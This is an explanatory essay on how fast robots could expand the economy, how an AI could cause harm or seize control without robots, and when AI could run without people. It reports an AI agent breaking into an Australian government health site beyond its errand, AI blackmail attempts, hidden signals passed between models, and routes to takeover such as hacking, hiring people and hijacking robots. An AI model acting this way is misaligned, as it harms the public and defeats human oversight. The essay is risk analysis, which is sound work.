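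Robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix, compared with about 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. In the technical tables, making robots ten times as expensive and using ten times as much computing for each worker replaced raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present hours. Growth is still fast, but the change is large, so the tables don't quite support Binder's conclusion that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect growth. This scenario is also the closest the calculation comes to a world in which robots wear out quickly.

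#### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest assumption, made in the third step, is that robots can do every physical job in the supply chain, from repairing a blast furnace to laying cable, and that engineers have already finished designing them. The calculation therefore covers only what could happen after the robotics lag, if governments and owners allowed it, and not how long the lag would last.

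Raw materials are less of a problem, except for oil. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that an economy running on nuclear power, or on solar power with batteries, would double in about a year and a half at wartime hours, before allowing for construction delays or consumption.

Other assumptions make the estimate too slow. The calculation keeps the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive and machines comparatively cheap. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers but less equipment for each ton of steel, so an economy with cheap robot labour might do better to copy it. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for such changes, removes offices and other things that only human workers need, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight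 months. Building delays would then matter more, because a factory that takes six months to finish would produce nothing for most of a doubling time or longer.

Computer chips are a harder case. One reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be tricky with current technology. The reader said this could plausibly be the main bottleneck, but was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment required, but said he hadn't investigated in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. A small share of cost is poor evidence that a part is easy to make. For example, reducers are only one of a robot's many components, but they would be the first to run short if humanoid production grew quickly.

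### Starting from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so it would have to change first. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models that change while keeping people's consumption at its present level or higher. It tracks the output of electricity and other utilities, which grows slowly because power stations need so much equipment.

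If people invested half of all output and new equipment took six months to come into use, energy output would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. In a version with no building delays and with plants running wartime hours, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. This is broadly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimate that 5 to 15 million humanoids a year could be built three years after a surge in demand, although they worked from gearboxes and factory floors instead of national accounts.

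If investors were reluctant at first, the economy would take surprisingly little extra time to double, because exponential growth would make up for most of the shortfall. In a simplified version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into automated industry, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%.

### If some jobs still need people

Production can stall at a single step that nobody has automated. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that many arguments against explosive growth name such a bottleneck without working out how much growth it would permit. Binder estimates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

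Suppose 100 people work in an economy, five of them splicing power cables, and robots take over all the other jobs. The other 95 people learn to splice cables, so the economy can have twenty times as much cable and twenty times as much of everything that depends on it. Growth then stops unless somebody automates splicing. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

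The example requires people to be able to switch jobs, which would be easier if AI directed them. It also depends heavily on the share of work that robots can't do. If robots could do only half of the work, output could only double. A general-purpose robot, which by definition does *most* manual tasks, might still leave quite a lot for people to do.

The economists Jones and Tonetti take such "weak links" much more seriously. In a preliminary paper, they project that faster automation will raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, because the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. They used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated, which they call the weakest part of their results. Their history of the private business sector is more solid. They calculate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if no new tasks had been automated after 1950.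 Automating new tasks therefore adds much more than improving the machines that do old ones. This fits both Binder's result and their own, since he assumes that all the tasks have been automated and they assume that automation spreads slowly.

### Restrepo's model and Bara's revision

Economists have also asked who would receive the income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, describes an economy in which people or computers can do each kind of work:

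work done = human labour + computing power ÷ α

Here α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo calls a kind of work a "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy, and "supplementary" if the economy can grow without it, as with live entertainment. He assumes α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work. This includes physical work, because computers can control machines, and he counts the energy they use as part of the computing power.

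All bottleneck work then becomes automated, and output grows as fast as computing power. People can still earn wages, but only up to the cost of the computing that would replace them. If human work is worth one unit of computing power and computers supply the other 99, labour's share of income is 1%. As computing power grows, that share approaches zero.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that the transition could be long. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, in which human workers remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. But they argue that growth may not require automating every task, which helps Binder's case.

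Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption. For some essential physical tasks, α is infinite, so no amount of computing can replace people. He then treats desk work and physical work as two ingredients that can partly make up for each other:

output = A × (desk work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

In this formula, A is general productivity and β measures the importance of physical work. Computers do the desk work and people do the physical work, so labour's share of income settles at β instead of falling to zero. If the number of workers and their productivity stay fixed, output grows at (1 − β) times the growth rate of computing power.

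The proof needs only one essential physical task that machines can't do, but it assumes that humans do *all* physical work. If robots did most of it, labour's share would be much smaller. Bara also gives an example in which α is finite but very large, and machines take over physical work after about 92 years. That example assumes computing power grows by only 22% a year. If it doubled every year, machines would take over after about 27 years. The example also assumes that each hour of manual work takes 10²¹ operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. That is roughly thirty times the top of Erdil's range for everything the human brain does, including manual work.

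Workers can keep a positive share of income even when the economy grows very fast. The table shows what happens when machine inputs double every year and the supply of human work stays fixed. The middle column uses Bara's formula, and the last uses Binder's example, in which nothing can make up for a shortage of the human task.

| Importance of work that only people can do | If machines can partly make up for it | If they can't |
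|---|---|---|
| 5% | Output doubles about every 13 months, without limit | Growth stops at 20 times today's output |
| 50% | Output doubles every 2 years, without limit | Growth stops at twice today's output |

Bara is more optimistic than Binder about growth in one respect, because his economy has no ceiling. He assumes that people will always have some essential tasks, while Binder assumes that AI will automate those tasks within a few doublings. Until then, the last essential workers in Binder's economy could also earn very high wages. Restrepo expects large temporary wage premiums for people whose work can't yet be automated, if progress in AI is the bottleneck to automation.

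Which jobs are left therefore matters as much as how many are left. An economy of machines can grow without hairdressers or babysitters, but it needs people or robots to put up power lines. Power-line installers and riggers were among the occupations least exposed to AI in Schaal's index, and an industrial explosion would need many of both.

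## How AI could cause serious harm without robots of its own

An AI could do damage without robots that can put up power lines. It could break into computer systems, pay or persuade people to act for it, pass instructions to workers who don't know where the instructions come from, or take over machines already connected to a network.

Whether these methods are enough depends on whether the outcome is large-scale harm or takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. A blackout could kill thousands of people even if engineers restored power within two weeks and shut down the AI that caused it. A takeover would have to survive whatever people did in response for years, and people or machines would have to keep the power stations running throughout.

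### Breaking into computers

The clearest recent case happened on June 18, 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI. An agent researching public spending on medicines requested statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, from a government website, which blocked some of its requests. The agent bypassed the restrictions, reached the systems behind the site and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It viewed unpublished totals and the names of internal files but no personal or financial records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

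The breach was minor in terms of what the agent saw. By comparison, a 2022 attack on the insurer Medibank exposed the personal and health data of about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The delays in finding and reporting the breach are more worrying. The government's own systems failed to detect the agent. OpenAI found the breach on August 11, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' behaviour, and took another 30 days to tell the government, by emailing a public mailbox.

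The agent broke in because that helped with an errand, though nobody had asked it to attack anything. Cyprus Mail reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems. A more capable agent with a harmful aim might get into more important systems and stay there for weeks. But a statistics website doesn't operate any equipment. To cause a long blackout, an AI would have to reach the computers that control a power grid and do damage that engineers couldn't quickly undo. Hacking is also much more useful for stopping machines than for building or repairing them, so it would help an AI cause harm more than it would help it keep control.

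### Money and persuasion

A reader told Lee in a discussion at Understanding AI that anyone with an internet connection can earn money from remote work and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. An AI that could do all remote work could do this too. A copy that escaped from its developer might even charge less than the original, because it wouldn't have to earn back the cost of its training. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* suggests that an AI might also rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people.

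Lee doubts that an AI could build an army, even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. He argues that large factories would need permits, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would need a port and an airport before it could start on the factories, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make plenty of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war also takes heavy equipment. This is a good argument against secret armies, but it has less force against an AI that wanted to cause one disaster or buy influence over a government. Such an AI could spend far less and would not need to build anything.

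The evidence about persuasion is better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. On the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* describes what happened when OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, partly to replace it with one that flattered people less. The number of users who demanded GPT-4o back surprised some of OpenAI's researchers. The model had flattered people out of habit, without trying to win supporters, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smarter AI could do if it tried.

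Lee had argued in another discussion at Understanding AI that an AI would be bad at persuading people, because people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, and especially in person, while an AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone face to face. GPT-4o's users show that people can become strongly attached to an AI through a screen. But they were asking a company for a product they liked, so their protest is weak evidence that they would have broken the law for the model or kept a secret for it for a year.

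Blackmail doesn't depend on trust, and AI systems have already attempted it, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* Blackmail might get an AI one password or one delivery, but it is a risky way to run a large organisation because every new victim might go to the police.

### People who follow instructions

Language models have already brought people together in the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares mention models that planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it, and a model whose output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Some online services now let software agents hire people for errands. But going to a parade is pleasant, costs little and takes one evening, whereas an AI planning a catastrophe might need people to do dangerous or suspicious work for months.

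People could help an AI without knowing it. One of Lee's readers pointed out that Amazon warehouse staff pick and pack items as a computer directs, so an AI that controlled the computer could send goods anywhere without the staff noticing. An AI inside a navigation service could likewise steer thousands of drivers into a traffic jam. Lee thanked the reader for the examples but had trouble seeing how an AI could get from traffic jams and consumer drones to taking over the world.

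Secrecy also becomes harder as a project grows. Lee wrote that if a stranger starts asking employees oddly specific questions, their company is likely to work out what is going on and tell them to stop answering. Another reader replied that large organisations still fall for phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords. Both are probably right, since a trick that works once may not work repeatedly on the same company.

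### Machines that are already connected

The more robots there are, the less an AI would depend on people. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. It thinks existing security practices could reduce this risk if people applied them properly.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers and recommended a response to such a crisis. An exercise like this can expose gaps in a government's plans, but it can't show how easily an AI could seize the robots.

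Today's robots would also be of limited use to an AI. Most robots made today are vacuum cleaners and drones, and very few are humanoids. An AI could injure someone with a hijacked drone but couldn't use it to repair a transformer, so today's robots would help it cause harm much more than they would help it stay in control.

Lee's preferred safeguard is to keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure. One reader suggested that repair robots should take orders only from an on-site operator, who might supervise up to ten of them. Another objected that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless internet connection, and proposed restricting human-level dexterity instead because it is easier to detect. That rule would be easier to enforce, but it would give up most of the economic benefit of general-purpose robots.

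### Why a superintelligence might need very few hands

None of these cases comes close to an AI takeover. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares write about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, so the weakness of today's systems doesn't refute their argument.

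They argue that an AI on the internet can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and that it can pay, trick, blackmail or simply ask people to do physical tasks. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison slightly overstates the AI's position, because a crime boss usually has a gang before going to prison.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that wanted robots could get them by hacking or by deceiving their owners. Companies might also put AI in charge of fleets of robots voluntarily. The longer AI takes to become superintelligent, the more robots there will be for it to take. A short or negative robotics lag would therefore make a takeover easier, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a long lag would prevent one.

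Their reason is that a superintelligence could use biology, which they think might require only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. They describe trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood" and argue that an AI that understood biochemistry deeply enough could design living factories of its own. They guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to do so. If they are right, it could grow its machinery and skip most of the slow work of building robots.

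### Lee's case that people would stay in control

Lee expects AI to improve quickly enough that the danger is worth taking seriously. But in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he says he thinks the weakest step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the one from intelligence to power over the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that AI systems are hard to predict because engineers grow them through training instead of designing them piece by piece. They say the same of evolution, which nobody could have expected to produce the peacock's tail. Lee replies that living things are also too complex to predict fully, so even a superintelligence would have to test any organisms it designed, and experiments are slow and often fail.

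The two claims are compatible, since a superintelligence could predict cells much better than people can without predicting them perfectly. Lee's point about speed is harder to answer. Breeders changed crops and dogs enormously before anyone knew about DNA, but they needed many generations of trial and error.

Lee and a reader argued about how much testing intelligence can replace. Lee gave the example of a rocket launch, which nobody can simulate atom by atom. Engineers have to simplify, and only a physical test shows whether they simplified correctly. A supplier may also have given them the wrong specifications for a part. The reader answered that engineers can build a skyscraper without first watching several collapse, because they reuse what earlier builders learned. The reader added that a hostile AI wouldn't have to eliminate tests, only to run few enough of them, quickly enough, to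 stay ahead of people. That is a fair correction, but a new skyscraper has much more in common with earlier skyscrapers than a new organism has with any organism people have already designed.

Lee also thinks comparisons with chess are misleading. Chess players begin with equal forces and can see the whole board, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, but political power stayed with Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, because only governments could organise the work. When a reader brought up the European conquest of North America, Lee replied that the Europeans won because of the weapons and diseases they brought and were not inherently smarter.

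People could also ask other AIs for help. A person who would lose to a chess program can run a second copy of it, follow its advice and win about half the time. Lee expects that the first superhuman AI will be only slightly smarter than the best people and that competitors will catch up within months. But a few months could matter a lot, because at the pace METR reported in November, a company less than four months behind would have AI with half the leader's time horizon.

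The helpers might also be unreliable. According to The Argument, one AI passed its preference for a particular animal to another through what looked like an ordinary list of numbers. This shows that people can't always tell what AIs are communicating to each other, though it is far from a conspiracy.

Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His view is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's than it seems, because both sides think people might hand over control without resisting. They disagree mainly about whether an AI could take control from people who were trying to keep it.

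### RAND's four conditions for extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could kill every human being. They set aside whether an AI would want to, Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They studied nuclear war, disease and climate change, and expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

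Researchers found that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. They considered disease a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000 survivors, the pathogen would have to kill all but one person in two million, counting people who had gone into isolation. Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them made without anyone stopping it.

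The team drew four conditions from these scenarios, and an AI would have to meet all of them. It would need robots to meet some of the conditions but not others.

| Condition | Does it require robots? |
|---|---|
| The AI adopts extinction as a goal | No |
| It gains control of the physical systems behind the threat, such as chemical plants | Not if it can use networks or the plants' staff |
| It persuades people to help, and hides its actions for long enough | No |
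| It can carry on without people to support it | Yes, or some other replacement for human labour |

Only the last condition requires something to replace human physical labor. A long lag in robotics would therefore be a strong obstacle to deliberate extinction, but a much weaker one to disasters short of extinction. Vermeer says the study did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society on its own.

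The chance of meeting all four conditions for extinction depends on how closely they are connected. Suppose each has a 30% chance of coming true. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. But an AI clever enough to hide a vast plot is probably also good at taking over chemical plants. If the first condition has a 30% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.8³, or about 15%. These numbers are only illustrations. Vermeer gives no such estimate, but he considers it plausible that somebody could create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

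### Does an AI have to kill everyone to win?

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND set the bar too high, because an AI could take control without killing everyone, as conquerors usually do. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. An AI that gained control in this way could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the survivors, including whether to kill them.

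The objection is right that control can require far less killing than extinction, but the example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded. The Dutch surrendered to soldiers who could occupy their cities and arrest anyone who resisted. Governing a city after bombing it takes many more people than the bombing did, and an AI without robots would need those people to keep obeying it after they understood what they were part of.

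RAND's full report is also less reassuring about harm short of extinction than Vermeer's article is. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, it treats two of the three ways that AI could lead to nuclear war as serious risks. AI could deceive the people who have authority over the weapons or gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems, and neither would require a robot. The Sociable describes the report as finding that AI could cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

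### Intelligence, cooperation and time

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* traces part of the dispute to a definition. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which treats understanding and acting as one thing. This makes a superintelligence powerful by definition, so the open question is whether better reasoning alone would produce one. A person can accept that AI will reason better than people and still doubt that this would be enough. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin now expects the industry to create minds as intelligent as ours in every sense, but still thinks mastery of the physical world has to come from interacting with it.

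Intelligence can probably replace physical trials more in some fields than in others. Where the physics is well understood and there are plenty of past results, as with skyscrapers, a better mind can skip most trials. It can skip fewer in biology, and fewer still in politics, where people change their behaviour once they notice they are being manipulated. This counts against the claim that a superintelligence could design new life within a week, but it doesn't rule out that one could do so more slowly, through experiments that nobody notices.

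How much human cooperation an AI needs also depends on its aim. It might be able to start a war by deceiving one official for ten minutes, but to stay in power it would need a huge number of people to keep working for years. Cotra and Lee discussed people wearing cameras and earpieces and doing whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks a society could run this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra pointed out that if an AI needed at most a few thousand people, it might manage with some it had coerced and some who had willingly changed sides.

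People might put up with more than Lee expects if the AI were their employer. An AI that ran a large, profitable company would have thousands of employees who followed its instructions for ordinary wages, and most would see no reason to object. But employees can resign, courts can freeze the company's money, and a government can cut off the power to its computers. An AI that relied on such a company would therefore have to avoid alarming people for as long as it needed them.

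The two sides also imagine different AIs. Lee considers one slightly smarter than the best people, with competitors close behind, and his arguments work well for that case. The Argument grants that an AI able to do anything any human has ever done, with long-term plans and no particular wish for people to live happily, could probably kill us. The first kind of AI might help to produce the second. If it were helping its developer train the next model, it could try to pass its own aims on to a more capable successor. It would need access to the company's computers to do this, but no robots.

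## When AI could survive without people

An AI that had taken control would still run on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People now provide all of these. If everyone died tomorrow, most of the computers would probably stop within days or weeks.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for the end of that dependence. AI is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely with the machinery already in place. That machinery includes its chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that maintain those industries. According to Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could carry on civilization if all humans vanished and it had robot bodies.

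Buterin's definition assumes that the AI has robots, whereas Cotra's requires somebody to have built them. If AI could run every power station through robots while people still did the work, it would meet his definition but probably not hers. Cotra doesn't expect a long gap between AI meeting the first definition and meeting the second. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology is ready.

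### Killing everyone too soon

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. An AI with any long-term aim therefore has a reason to keep people alive until it is self-sufficient, which is why RAND's conditions for extinction include the AI being able to operate without people.

This protection fails if the AI doesn't care whether it survives. Alexey Turchin notes in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI could kill everybody and itself without robots. It might have a goal it could achieve quickly, or a person might have told it to do as much damage as possible. An AI that wanted to survive could also overestimate how well its machines would cope alone.

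The protection also doesn't apply to harm that nobody planned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes two ways in which automated services could fail together. They might share a weakness, so that one faulty update stops water pumps and hospital computers on the same day. Or one failure might cause the next, for example if a blackout stops the pumps and the hospital then runs out of water. Such a collapse could kill a great many people, but the paper stresses that widespread failure is not in itself an existential catastrophe. Anyone who claims that it would be one has to explain why the survivors could never recover.

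Cotra thinks AI systems might securely control the world while still depending on people for important physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions.

### What would have to keep running

Robots would first have to keep the electricity on, because everything else stops without it. They would have to run power stations, repair lines after storms and replace worn-out transformers. They would also have to maintain the data centres, which Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) puts at a few thousand sites worldwide. Swapping a failed server is one of the easier jobs, since the racks are standard and the owner can design the building around the robot.

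Making a new server is much harder. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. According to *The Silicon Leash*, only one company, ASML, makes these machines, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A factory that can use the machines costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. The raw materials come from all over the world. Globaia traces quartz to Spruce Pine in North Carolina, neon to Ukrainian steel mills, and a film inside graphics processors to Brazilian sugarcane. Somebody has to mine or grow these materials, refine them, ship them, and repair the mining equipment and the ships.

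An AI that only wanted to survive could do without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Chipmakers sold powerful processors before they began using these machines commercially around 2019, so the AI could use older methods and run more slowly. Those methods would still require a large industry.

Engineers who design self-copying factories for space use the word "closure" for a system's ability to copy all its parts without further supplies from outside. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) explains that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, because making electronics takes heavy, specialised equipment. Designers therefore plan to send the chips from Earth. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) calls such supplies "vitamins", and the machines it describes can copy themselves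 only until the vitamins run out. For an AI without people, chips are the most important of these supplies, because its mind runs on them and its robots need them too.

AI would begin with a large stock of chips, though. If 10% of the world's still-working AI chips failed each year and nobody made more, half would still work after about six and a half years (0.9⁶·⁶ ≈ 0.5). Cotra suggests that AI systems could at first run more copies on the same hardware by distilling themselves into smaller models. They might therefore have several years to get a chip factory working, provided they could keep the power on.

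Lasting "indefinitely" also means surviving rare disasters. Techno-Science's *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?* gives the example of a solar storm like the one in 1859, which disrupted telegraph networks. A storm that strong might disable the power grid and the machines that would have repaired it. The article cites a study that put the chance of such a storm at 3% to 10.3% per decade, and says the chance of a resulting blackout over several centuries is close to 100%. The chance of at least one such storm in 300 years is about 96% at the higher rate, but only 60% at the lower one. AIs could still survive a storm, because it does most of its damage by driving currents through long power lines, and disconnected robots and transformers in a warehouse should mostly survive. Cotra lists such storms among the risks that a self-sufficient population might have to prepare for.

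### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI could gradually become less dependent on people. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three thresholds by asking how much output an industry would lose if nobody could work in it. At present, every industry would lose 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farming much more productive, but if people stopped farming, the machines would sit idle.

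An industry reaches *adequacy* when losing its people would cut output by less than 100%, because machines can produce something by themselves, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a chess program down or make it play worse.

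Write H for the share of output lost without people and M for the share lost without AI. The thresholds are then

adequacy: H < 100%

parity: H < M

supremacy: H < 0

H and M don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Farming might lose over 90% of its output without machinery and would lose all of it without people.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories and power stations. The parity dates below are medians from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, in which Ryan Greenblatt compares his forecasts with hers. All the forecasts were made in 2026.

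| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Cotra: within a couple of years, and possibly already | No later than parity |
| Parity | Cotra: early 2030; Greenblatt: early 2031 | Cotra: mid-2032; Greenblatt: late 2034 |
| Supremacy | Cotra: within a year of parity, so around 2031 | After parity, once there are enough robots |

Greenblatt's production milestone is more demanding than Cotra's because it also covers everything needed to win a war. He measures parity by comparison with going back to the AI of 2020, rather than with having no AI. He also warns that subtracting one median from another overstates the wait he expects between milestones, because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time and these chances add up.

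Other evidence suggests that adequacy in research is close. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, concluded in May that everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI development was in place, though not yet everything needed for the creative side. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. That is a much higher bar than adequacy, and the model's assumptions are deliberately conservative.

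People probably won't notice when AI reaches adequacy, the point where it could just barely do research alone, because a company with such an AI would have no reason to send its researchers home. Cotra expects a similarly unclear period for self-sufficiency, when many robots are at work, a few people still do some jobs, and it is hard to tell whether those people could be replaced.

Even adequacy in production might not make AI self-sufficient. If machines working alone made chips more slowly than existing chips failed, the AI population would shrink, at least at first. This may partly explain why Cotra's median date for production parity is mid-2032, while she gave self-sufficiency about a 50% chance within ten years.

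Her production dates follow closely on her research dates because she expects research supremacy to produce AI that learns new skills, including controlling robots, mining ore and making chips, from orders of magnitude less data. The remaining work would mainly be building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. If AI research sped up without producing such AI, her production dates would lose most of their support.

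### Ten years or fifty

When Cotra and Lee debated in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance below 10% within twenty years, gave a median estimate of fifty years, and thought there was a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the necessary human abilities to the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots he thinks AI would need. Since his overall median is fifty years, he must expect the first such robot to take about three or four decades. Manufacturing may be faster than he expects, because Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly make millions of humanoids a year within three years of a surge in demand. But even if manufacturing took no time, most of the gap between his estimate and Cotra's would remain.

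#### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know the settings a particular machine needs, and much of this knowledge exists only in their heads.

Cotra has two answers. The first is that companies will already have trained AI to do these jobs, because automating them is profitable. The second is that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee's people could do that too, and he still thinks they would need decades, so her second answer requires AI to learn from experiments much more efficiently than people do.

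The first answer is stronger, as long as AI still has people to learn from. An AI that watched a chip factory for five years could record every setting and every fault, but its knowledge would have gaps where faults are rare. A fault that occurs once in ten years can't appear ten times in five years of recordings from one factory, though it might in recordings from fifty factories. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why such gaps take time to close. A system has to meet failures in real use before it can learn from them, and people may not want to be test subjects while it does.

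#### The last one per cent

Lee expects robots to do 95–99% of many jobs while a person does the rest, such as unloading a driverless lorry. Companies may stop there, because hiring one person to finish the job is cheaper than designing a robot that never needs help. He also points out that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

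Cotra agrees that specialised machines will do much of the work but expects general-purpose robots to do the rest. She compares this with software, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, using methods that were no use for anything else. Then language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. If physical skills follow the same pattern, developers won't have to separately automate tasks such as crawling under a floor to connect a cable.

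The comparison suits the software that controls robots, and there are early signs of the broad training she has in mind. But it doesn't address Lee's worry about the body. He suggests that a hand able to work for decades and heal its own cuts might need a different kind of technology from steel and plastic. He compares this to aeroplanes, which outperform birds at many things but still can't land on a branch.

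#### Would it pay?

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure. TSMC would save thousands of salaries, but a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars earns much more from its machines than it could save on staff, and the machines might not run faster. He guessed that most of the routine work was already automated.

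Cotra replied that the money would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to expand, especially in America. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable but thought the same unwritten expertise might be the bottleneck.

Cotra has the better case about chip factories, but the incentive to automate fully weakens further up the supply chain, as Collier pointed out. A quartz mine or a maker of replacement valves gains little from removing its last few workers, and AI self-sufficiency requires removing all of them. Only cheap general-purpose robots would make that worth doing everywhere. Fast growth would add to the incentive, because a mine that has to double its output every year may run out of people to hire.

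### How many people would an AI still need?

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones may be more useful for policy. One is based on how many people a given population of AI systems still needs. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions, though nobody has counted.

The number of people an AI depends on determines whose cooperation it needs. If it depends on tens of millions of people in dozens of countries, it needs functioning societies, with farmers to feed the workers and governments that let them go to work. Any large group could stop the machines by refusing to work. If a few thousand people are enough, willing or coerced helpers could do the work, and the AI would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

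Suppose the AI industry and its suppliers need 30 million people today, and robots take over the same share of everyone's work. Reducing the number of people needed to thousands would then require automating more than 99.9% of the work.

| Share of work that robots do | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Lee thinks even this is too optimistic because of geography. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the 1% of its work that robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least four workers on 40-hour weeks, so a supply chain with 20,000 such sites would need over 80,000 people, however little each of them did. Lee guesses that an AI directing human workers through cameras and earpieces would need tens of millions of them. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of people would be enough,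 with millions of robots doing nearly everything.

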